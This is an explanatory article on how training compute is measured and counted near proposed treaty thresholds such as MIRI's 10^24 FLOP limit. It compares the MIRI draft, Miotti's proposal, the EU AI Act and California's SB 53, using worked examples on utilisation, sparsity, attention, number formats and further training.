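# Disputes over counting training compute near a treaty threshold

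## Why would states disagree about whether a training run broke a compute limit?

A compute limit forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Several researchers have proposed an international treaty built around such a limit, to stop the development of AI more capable than people until someone knows how to make it safe. No such treaty is in force, but the drafts are specific enough to test against difficult cases. It is easy to construct cases in which two governments could examine the same training run and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was legal.

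### Training, and the reason for counting it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly, each time making the model slightly better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. One episode of training is called a training run. During a run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can go back if the run crashes or turns out badly.

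Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training is the first large stage, in which the model is trained on a very large, general body of data. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on narrower examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favour whatever scored well.

All of this takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

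Treaty drafters care about what a model can do, and they use the number of operations as a stand-in for it. The fullest public draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and they want to stop a dangerous model before it exists. A developer can estimate operations in advance. Scher and colleagues also consider operations relatively easy to define and measure, and they attribute recent advances in AI first of all to the growing amount of computation used in training.

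However, a given amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Their draft therefore also restricts some research into better methods and lets officials change the compute limits.

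### The treaty drafts

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. It imagines a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would accept three thresholds:

- a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP;
- for any run above 10^22 FLOP, a report before the run starts, with an estimate of the total, followed by approval and monitoring.

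The limit above which training is prohibited is ordinarily 10^24 FLOP, and the declaration threshold is 10^22. Runs between the two are legal but monitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The main limit is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of those older models, and no treaty can recall them. A treaty can still forbid large modifications to them, which is why post-training has its own limit.

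Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because it is below the level at which they expect models trained with current methods to be dangerous, and they wanted a buffer in case methods improve. The choice is a judgement, which they present as open to revision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three numbers and asks readers to treat many of its figures as guesses.

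Before MIRI's version, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, with a regulated tier starting at 10^21. Scher and colleagues use the same 10^24 limit, but they ban training runs above it. Miotti would ban AI systems above the limit, including their possession and use, and would measure each system by the compute required to develop it.

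Governments have taken up neither draft. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and diplomacy in 2026 has produced much smaller agreements. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). President Trump also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in a September speech at the United Nations (quoted in Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

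Legislators have gone further than diplomats. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence at home and commit the country to seeking agreements against it abroad. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by capability, such as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and gives no compute figure. Scher and colleagues avoided defining systems by capability.

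The bill's critics have already noted that its qualitative wording is open to dispute. Among other traits, it would outlaw the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites this wording alongside a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reasonable people could argue for years about whether a doubling counts as "greatly". Scher and colleagues argue that a quantitative cap avoids such disputes over wording. That seems right, but states could still disagree about how someone calculated a training run's compute figure.

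### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Compute thresholds already exist in law, but they are higher and serve a different purpose. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model does not warrant the classification despite exceeding the threshold.

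The American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above that threshold, counting later fine-tuning, to publish safety information and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. S. 2938, a 2025 federal bill that Congress has not passed, would also use it to define an "advanced" AI system, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

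California, New York and the EU let developers cross these compute thresholds and keep their models, but doing so triggers obligations. Few models come near the thresholds. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the draft, cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Many more models would be near a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### Two kinds of dispute

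Suppose a state declares that a training run on its territory used 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a rival says it used 1.1 × 10^24. Only the lower figure would be legal under the MIRI draft. The gap could have either of two quite different causes.

The two states may disagree about what counts toward the limit. They could share every log file and still disagree, because they are applying different counting rules to the same facts. Suppose a model's pre-training used 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and its post-training used another 9 × 10^22, for a total of 1.04 × 10^24. Each run is under its own limit in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues define their limits by the run, so a lawyer applying their definition could call the model legal. Miotti counts the compute required to develop the system, and a lawyer applying that rule would have a good case that the model is banned.

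States could disagree even about the unit. Computers can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16 or 8, and developers now do much of their training in the shorter formats because it is faster. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which, read literally, excludes most of the arithmetic in a modern run. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the higher of the total in the format actually used and its equivalent in 16-bit operations. It is harder to write a definition that settles which operations belong to the final model when a developer has used a second model to write the training data, abandoned three attempts before the one that worked, or merged checkpoints from separate runs.

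Alternatively, the states may accept the same rule but disagree about how much computation took place. An outside government has to infer the total, for example from the number of chips, how long they ran and their utilisation, meaning the share of their theoretical peak speed that the run achieved. Utilisation is the least certain of these. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and a utilisation of 50 per cent, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. At 40 per cent, the same chips would reach only 8 × 10^21 FLOP in that time and the run would not need declaring, though the building and machines would look the same. On a cluster large enough to approach 10^24 FLOP, the same difference of ten percentage points can determine whether a run is legal or banned.

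Disputes over measurement and disputes over counting rules need different remedies. Better instruments can help establish a chip's utilisation, but the treaty has to specify whether an abandoned run counts. A real dispute would probably involve both problems. For example, a rival's intelligence service might see a cluster busy for 90 days and estimate a total above the limit, and the developer might reply that a third of that time went on runs that crashed. Whether this is true is a matter of measurement, but whether it helps the developer depends on the counting rule. A government with something to hide could switch from one argument to the other whenever the first began to fail.

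### Why a ban makes both sharper

Under a reporting duty, a developer that is unsure of its total can simply file the report anyway. Filing means some paperwork and some scrutiny, but after that nobody has much reason to care whether the true figure was slightly above or below the threshold.

Under a ban, the cautious course is to stop well short of the limit, but that means giving up some of the capability that more computation would have produced. Developers therefore have a motive to train right up to the limit, and their rivals have a motive to suspect them of exceeding it. If that reasoning holds, a ban should draw runs close to the limit, where a small error in the count or a small difference in the rule can change whether a run counts as a violation.

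A treaty limit also leaves less time to settle a dispute than a notification rule does. A company that notifies a regulator late can still correct the mistake, but once a model is finished, its owner can secretly copy the weights, and no later ruling can undo the training. Miotti's draft would have states show that they can halt a run before it crosses the limit or immediately afterwards. To do that, someone must know the running total during training, and the parties must already agree on what counts toward it.

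The consequences of a violation also give states a reason to disagree. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would assume that any development that breaks the limits without explicit authorisation is aimed at creating superintelligence. The wording does not distinguish a two per cent excess from a hundredfold one. According to MIRI, a state would have five days to respond to an inquiry, and a violation could lead to extra monitoring, sanctions or, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action.

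This fits awkwardly with the reasons for choosing 10^24. If the limit leaves a buffer below the danger level, as Scher and colleagues intend, then a run of 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one of 0.98 × 10^24, but only the first is presumed to have a forbidden aim. The harsh rule can be defended because intentions are harder to verify than operations, and a state that really was building superintelligence would be quick to blame a rounding error. But a harsher presumption also makes it harder for any government to admit that its own count was wrong.

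A company that disputes its classification under the EU's law can challenge the regulator in a court with authority over both. The MIRI draft leaves arbitration to a council whose first members would be the United States and China, the two states most likely to accuse each other.

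## How is training compute calculated?

A council judging a disputed training run would start from an estimate of its compute, which engineers can calculate in two standard ways. An architecture-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. A hardware-based estimate uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how much of their capacity was used. Both formulas are simple, and most of the room for disagreement is over what their variables stand for.

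### Counting from the model

Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all of their arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. As a token passes through the model, which engineers call the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token.

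Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. It takes two more multiply-and-add steps per parameter: one to carry the error back to the previous layer, and one to compute the correction to the parameter itself. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N, and a token costs 6N in all. Over D tokens of training data, the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should check themselves against the AI Act's thresholds, and give the estimate as one of two usual methods for calculating training compute.

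In a hypothetical case, called the example run, a developer trains a model on 7 trillion tokens, with 20 billion parameters working on each token. The total is 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (7 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The run is legal under a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it is 16 per cent below that limit.

### Counting from the chips

The European Commission's other formula is

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

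Suppose the same developer used 1,024 H100 chips for 24 days, which is 2,073,600 seconds. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, the cluster would have performed 2.1 × 10^24 operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive or for an earlier calculation to finish. With a utilisation of 40 per cent, the total is again 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

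*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives the usual range of utilisation as 20 to 60 per cent. So an outsider who knew only the chips and the dates could only estimate that the example run used between 4.2 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

The developer knows the utilisation better, but usually does not measure it directly on the chips. The common measure is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the definition that Google used for its PaLM model: the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, divided by the number it could process at peak speed. To work out the second number, engineers need the operations per token, which they take from the architecture, so the 6N is already part of the utilisation figure. Multiplying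 that figure by the number of chips, the training time and the peak speed per chip therefore gives the architecture-based count again. *Planner-R1* (2025) uses this method to recover a training total from logged utilisation.

This weakens a check that Erben and colleagues recommend: requiring developers to report both estimates and then looking for discrepancies. The check still has some value, because others may know how many chips a company has, and a developer who understated the size of its model would have to falsify the utilisation to match. But agreement between the two estimates is independent evidence only if the utilisation comes from a separate source, such as counters built into the chips.

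Developers also report several kinds of utilisation for a single run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. Those figures allow several calculations:

| Calculation for Beam's pre-training | Total FLOP |
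|---|---|
| Architecture-based, 6 × N × D | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware-based, 21% utilisation (steady running) | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Hardware-based, 18% utilisation (average over all steps, including slow restarts) | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware-based, 18% utilisation for only 77% of the time | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The 21 per cent is a true figure, but it describes the cluster on a good day. The 77 per cent is what Reflection AI calls goodput, the share of elapsed time that went into steps surviving in the final model. The rest went on crashes, recoveries, lost work and 1.7 days when the cluster was busy with something else. Only the last hardware-based figure covers roughly the same work as the architecture-based one, and it comes within a tenth of it. (Whether lost work ought to count is a separate matter, for the counting rule.)

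Erben and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that leans towards the lower one. For Beam, this would give 3.9 × 10^24, using the 18 per cent figure over the full 21.9 days. Here it would be better to explain the gap between the estimates than to average them, because idle time accounts for most of the gap.

An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, yet engineers often state utilisation against the 16-bit peak whatever format they used. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, does this for every chip. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does it for training in 4-bit numbers and notes that the result can exceed 100 per cent. This causes no error as long as analysts also multiply by the 16-bit peak. If the example run had used 8-bit arithmetic, and an analyst multiplied its reported 40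 per cent by the 8-bit peak, the total would be 1.7 × 10^24, and a legal run would look like a gross violation.

Even specialists cannot always tell how a utilisation figure was calculated. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which compares AI-written training software with existing programs, counts each type of operation separately. It leaves open whether MindSpeed, the existing program used for comparison on one type of chip, logs its speed using the same count or a coarser one.

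In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. Both preferences make sense, because a developer knows the model's exact architecture, while a regulator, and especially a rival state, may only ever see the chips.

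### Which parameters count

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Beam uses eight of the 256 experts in each such layer, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active for each token.

Using the total number of parameters in the formula instead of the active number would raise Beam's pre-training compute from 3.3 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 21. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, which is right if the aim is to count arithmetic, since idle experts perform none. The European Commission defines the N in its short formula (which it writes as P) as the total number of parameters, but it offers that formula only for some "dense" models, which use every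 parameter for every token. For other models, a developer has to count the operations in a full pass. This condition is easy to overlook, and an intelligence analyst who knew only the size of a model's weight files would not know the active number. The software behind *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses the total when the active count is missing.

A finer kind of sparsity sets half the parameters to zero in a regular pattern that lets some chips skip the zeros. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on the non-zero parameters. The hardware-based formula then needs the manufacturer's listed peak speed for the mode that skips zeros.

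Even in a dense model, some parameters are used in almost no arithmetic. The input embedding is a table where the computer looks up the numbers that represent each token, which requires no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of N. In the 8-billion-parameter model that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses, the excluded embedding holds 6.5 per cent of the parameters. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers ignore embeddings and other minor items as long as the approximations together change the total by less than 5 per cent. That is reasonable for a reporting duty, but near a threshold above which training is banned, the parties would need to agree on which items to ignore, because otherwise each would ignore the ones that suited it.

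Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while they train the rest. Frozen parameters still take part in the forward pass, and the error may still have to travel back through them, but developers don't need to compute corrections for them. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six. If 15 billion of the example run's 20 billion parameters were frozen, the total would fall to 6.3 × 10^23 operations.

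If the frozen part comes before every part being trained, the error does not have to pass through it, and each of its parameters requires only two operations. In the same example, the total would then be 4.2 × 10^23. Some developers might leave such a component out of the count. *Innata-0* (2026) reports a video-training run in which a frozen component first compressed every clip. Including that component's forward pass raised the count by 23 per cent and the reported utilisation from 25 to 31 per cent.

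### Long texts

A transformer also compares each token with others in the same text, a step called attention. These comparisons require arithmetic but have no parameters of their own, so 6 × N × D does not include them. The arithmetic they require per token grows with the length of the text.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out how much arithmetic an estimate based on parameter count misses. In a standard transformer, the ratio of missed to counted arithmetic is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. With texts of 1,024 tokens and a width of several thousand, the missed arithmetic adds a few per cent at most, so they left it out.

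The European Commission relies on the same result but appears to have copied it wrongly. Under its guidelines, a model is large enough for the short formula if its number of parameters, rather than its width, is well above one twelfth of the text length. For texts of 131,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000. Any modern language model has far more parameters than that, so the test excludes none of them, whereas a width well above 11,000 is much harder to reach.

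In practice the missing share varies a great deal:

- For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which saw texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5 per cent of its training, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the short formula with 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed count, a difference of about 6 per cent.
- Beam's attention took about 2 per cent, according to Reflection AI. Most of its layers look back only 512 tokens.
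- In two small models with texts of 4,096 tokens, *ForgeTrain* puts attention at 19 and 27 per cent of all operations.

The detailed formulas also differ in how they count attention. The one used for PaLM counts 12 operations for every 6 counted by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, extended to the backward pass. One reason to prefer the smaller count is that a model predicting the next word looks only at earlier tokens, so half of all possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, with texts of 8,192 tokens, attention is 22 per cent of the total under the PaLM formula. Using the smaller count would lower the total by 11 per cent.

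If attention took 22 per cent of the example run's compute, a full count would come to 1.08 × 10^24, which is over the limit. The developer could honestly declare 8.4 × 10^23 using the short formula and still be in breach under the full count.

### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers who run short discard some and recompute them during the backward pass. If they recompute all of them, each token goes through a second forward pass, and the compute per token rises from 6N to 8N FLOP.

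The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of the count. The Frontier Model Forum does too, reasoning that recomputation saves memory but doesn't improve the model's capabilities. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines FLOP by the "number of mathematical operations done", with no exception for repeated operations. With full recomputation, the example run would total 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP under the European convention and 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP under a literal reading of the MIRI draft.

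The argument for excluding recomputation is strong if the limit is a stand-in for capability, since two developers could train identical models but recompute different amounts because one had less memory. The exclusion is hard to check, however, because the chips still perform the recomputation that MFU leaves out. An inspector measuring the chips directly would see them running at 53 per cent of capacity instead of 40, and would need the training code to learn that a quarter of the arithmetic was repetition. Reflection AI needed no recomputation in Beam's pre-training but used it in full for reinforcement learning on long texts, so the correction can vary between stages of training a single model.

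### Number formats

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum does the same and explicitly includes integer arithmetic. Erben and colleagues justify equal counting on the grounds that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only slightly better than one trained in 16-bit.

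The MIRI draft uses the higher of a run's actual operation count and its 16-bit equivalent, which requires a conversion rate between formats. Scher and colleagues give none in their definition of FLOP, but elsewhere they weight a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it multiplies. On that basis, one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations, and one 8-bit operation equals half a 16-bit operation. The total for a 32-bit run therefore doubles, while an 8-bit run keeps its actual count because that is higher than the equivalent. The example run would stay at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic and rise to 1.7 × 10^24 in 32-bit.

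Few developers would do most of a large run in 32-bit arithmetic, because it is slow, so the doubling should rarely decide a case by itself. Runs that mix formats are harder to count. Reflection AI, for example, trained Beam mostly in a 16-bit format but kept some sensitive steps in 32-bit. Suppose a developer did 80 per cent of the example run's operations in 8-bit and 20 per cent in 32-bit. If the rule compares totals for the whole run, the 16-bit equivalent is 6.7 × 10^23 and the actual count is 8.4 × 10^23. The actual count is higher, so it applies, and the run is legal. If the rule applies to each operation separately, the 32-bit operations count double and the 8-bit operations count in full, which gives 1.01 × 10^24 and puts the run over the limit. The wording favours comparing totals, but it would be better for a treaty to state this explicitly.

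### One-bit training

Some experimental models, of which BitNet is the best known, use weights that take only two values, such as +1 and −1. Multiplying by +1 leaves a number unchanged and multiplying by −1 flips its sign, so a suitable chip can replace multiplication with addition and subtraction. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the 6 in the architecture-based formula to as little as 0.16. The example run would then total 2.2 × 10^22, far below the limit but about twice the declaration threshold.

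That figure conflicts with their own recommendation to count every operation equally, however little energy it uses. They derived the figure by comparing the energy that the two kinds of arithmetic use, and BitNet's uses about 38 times less. Removing the multiplications from the forward pass while keeping the additions at most halves the number of operations in that pass. The backward pass should save less, because the corrections to the weights still need more precise numbers. Counted this way, the example run would use more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

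Neither the European nor the MIRI rule settles which figure is right. Counting all operations equally requires deciding whether flipping a sign is an operation. Taking the higher of two counts prevents operations on short numbers from being counted as less, but the count still depends on the same decision. It may also depend on the chip. An ordinary chip can train a one-bit model by multiplying by +1 and −1 in full 16-bit arithmetic, which would bring the total back to 8.4 × 10^23. A specialised chip could produce the same weights with perhaps half as many operations. A treaty could avoid this by counting six operations per active parameter per token on any chip, but it would then limit a figure set by convention rather than the number of operations performed.

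## Does further training of an existing model count towards its total?

The example run stopped at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little below the limit. Most developers would then keep training the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and perhaps train it further months later. A treaty can apply its limit to each of these runs separately or to the total training compute used to produce the final weights.

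### Per-run and cumulative limits

Article IV of the MIRI draft limits each training run separately and has no provision for adding runs together. Suppose the developer of the example run followed it with five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run would be under its own limit, but the model's training would total 1.29 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, because their notes describe the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI". In a dispute, one government could cite the article and the other the notes.

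Inspectors offer some protection against splitting. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so either side could refuse the fifth run. Smaller runs need no approval, and the example run's 1,024 chips would perform 10^22 operations in under seven hours. A developer could do 100 runs just under 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's weights, and come close to 10^24 within a month without reporting any of them. The draft forbids states to break up chip clusters to evade monitoring, but it does not forbid breaking up runs.

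Further training counts towards a model's total under both European and Californian law. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and counts any later training by the same provider as part of the same model, even after release. A developer who starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to train them. The Californian threshold covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

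A cumulative limit fits the purpose of a ban better, since a model's capability depends on all the training in its weights, and developers can't avoid the limit by splitting a run. The main argument for a per-run limit is that it is easier to enforce. An inspector can approve one job before it starts and check it afterwards, without reconstructing the training history of a model that may have come from another country. A per-run limit also lets developers maintain their models. Under a cumulative limit of 10^24, the owner of a model at 9.9 × 10^23 could do very little further training, even to fix a security flaw. Officials could allow exceptions, and the MIRI draft already lets them authorise activities they consider safe.

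The cumulative laws are also open to dispute. SB 53 does not define "material", so a developer could call each of many small updates immaterial. The law is also unclear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Its definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, whoever carried it out, but it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A company could reasonably argue that only the computing power it used itself counts. In Europe, a recital to the AI Act refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", whereas the Commission's guidelines tell providers to track compute throughout the model's life. Those guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

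### When continued training becomes a new run

Applying a per-run limit requires knowing where one run ends and the next begins. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which covers almost all training but does not specify where a run starts or stops.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that a lawyer could plausibly count as one training run, two or five. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and trained it to write code. The company first continued the pre-training, mostly on texts of 32,000 tokens. It then moved to texts of 256,000 tokens, did a short round of fine-tuning, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning. It also used a checkpoint from the middle of the continued pre-training to train extra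 layers that speed up the model's output.

The safest test is whether the further training started from weights that earlier training had produced. If it did, it belongs to the same run, which makes a per-run limit a cumulative one. A pause is a poor dividing line because developers can schedule pauses, and crashes cause them anyway. A change of data or method can also be a poor dividing line because it can happen gradually. During reinforcement learning, for example, Cursor shifted towards harder tasks as training went on.

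A run's label also matters, because the limit for post-training is ten times lower. Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the initial optimisation before any adaptation to a task or domain, and they allow it to include reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer of the example run wants to add 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Counted as pre-training, this would bring the run to 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal, but counted as a separate post-training run, it would be 50 per cent over the limit. Developers would have good reason to start reinforcement learning early and call all of it pre-training.

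### Models made before the treaty

Under the MIRI draft, any training of a model created before the treaty counts as post-training, so each run is limited to 10^23 FLOP. A cumulative limit of 10^24 FLOP would make even trivial fine-tuning illegal for the many older models already above it, and no inspector could stop people from fine-tuning weights they had already downloaded.

Composer 2, which Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is a good test of the rule. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP allows training on about 0.52 trillion tokens. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's.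 If Moonshot had trained on only 7 trillion tokens, as in the example run, it would have used 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor about 4 × 10^24, or 40 times the post-training limit.

Robinson was responding to users who had spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor had an interest in stressing its own contribution. But for Cursor's training to be legal as a single run, on the same assumption about tokens, its share would have to be below 7 per cent rather than 75. The draft would therefore stop a retraining of this size unless the developer divided it into about 40 approved runs.

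The rule is less sensible for small models. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP before the treaty and wants to continue with another 3 × 10^23. The rule forbids doing this in a single run, even though it allows the developer to train a new model from scratch with the full 5 × 10^23. The developer would therefore have an incentive to claim that the old weights were new. The rule also leaves a gap for runs in progress when the treaty enters into force. If such a run's latest checkpoint counts as an existing AI, the rest of the run is post-training and the limit drops to 10^23.

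A simpler rule would count only training after the treaty's start date, with a threshold of 10^23 for older models and 10^24 for new ones. Nobody would then need to estimate how much compute went into a model before the treaty, but inspectors would still need to know which weights each run started from. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor to Composer 2 built on the same checkpoint of Moonshot's Kimi. Any of Composer 2's training that Cursor reused would count towards the new model, but none would if Cursor went back to Moonshot's weights.

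### Modifying another company's model

Under a separate European Commission rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional, and for most models it limits the documentation duty to the modification itself. If the original model is classified as posing systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must also assess and reduce those risks.

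Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original took. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission gives them a fallback:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is classified as posing systemic risk, which is a third of the 10^25 threshold for that class;
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise, which is a third of the 10^23 above which the Commission usually regards a model as general-purpose.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. It expected that a modification above one third would change a model significantly, but much smaller modifications can also do so. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3. The reinforcement learning used about one fifth as much compute as the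 base model's pre-training, yet it raised the score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 10 to 71 per cent. An outside company that did the same would not become a provider under the one-third rule. Under the MIRI draft, the same work would use about six times the post-training limit, assuming that the base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European rule can also produce different results for identical training, depending on who does it. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and someone adds another 2 × 10^24. If the original provider does this, the total passes 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does it, the addition is less than one third of the original compute, so that company has no new duties. Under the guidelines, work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, and control of the weights is a suggested test, but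 there is still room to dispute who did the training. The guidelines also leave open whether several modifications by one company add up.

None of this matters much when crossing the threshold only leads to paperwork. Under a treaty, though, a state could avoid a limit by having a second company continue training the first company's model. A limit relative to the original training compute would also permit the largest modifications to the largest models. It would allow 10^24 FLOP of further training for DeepSeek-V3, and ten times that for a model trained with ten times the compute. A ban needs an absolute limit on the total compute used to train a set of weights, regardless of who does the training.

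### Reinforcement learning uses compute twice

During reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts at a task before the developer can train it on them. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, and training on it takes the usual 6N.

Suppose the developer of the example run adds reinforcement learning on 3 × 10^11 tokens that the model has generated. The additional compute is:

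- generation: 2 × (2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP;
- updates: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Together these come to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and raise the model's cumulative total to 8.9 × 10^23. If the developer generated four attempts for every one used in training, generation alone would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the updates.

Rules differ on whether to count the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft probably counts it, because its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and it counts all the operations performed. For ordinary models, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which a developer could argue excludes generation. When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission includes compute used to generate private training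 data, even data the developer discards, but not compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts. With 7 × 10^11 tokens, the updates alone would take 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, below the MIRI draft's post-training limit, but adding generation would bring the run to 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP, above the limit.

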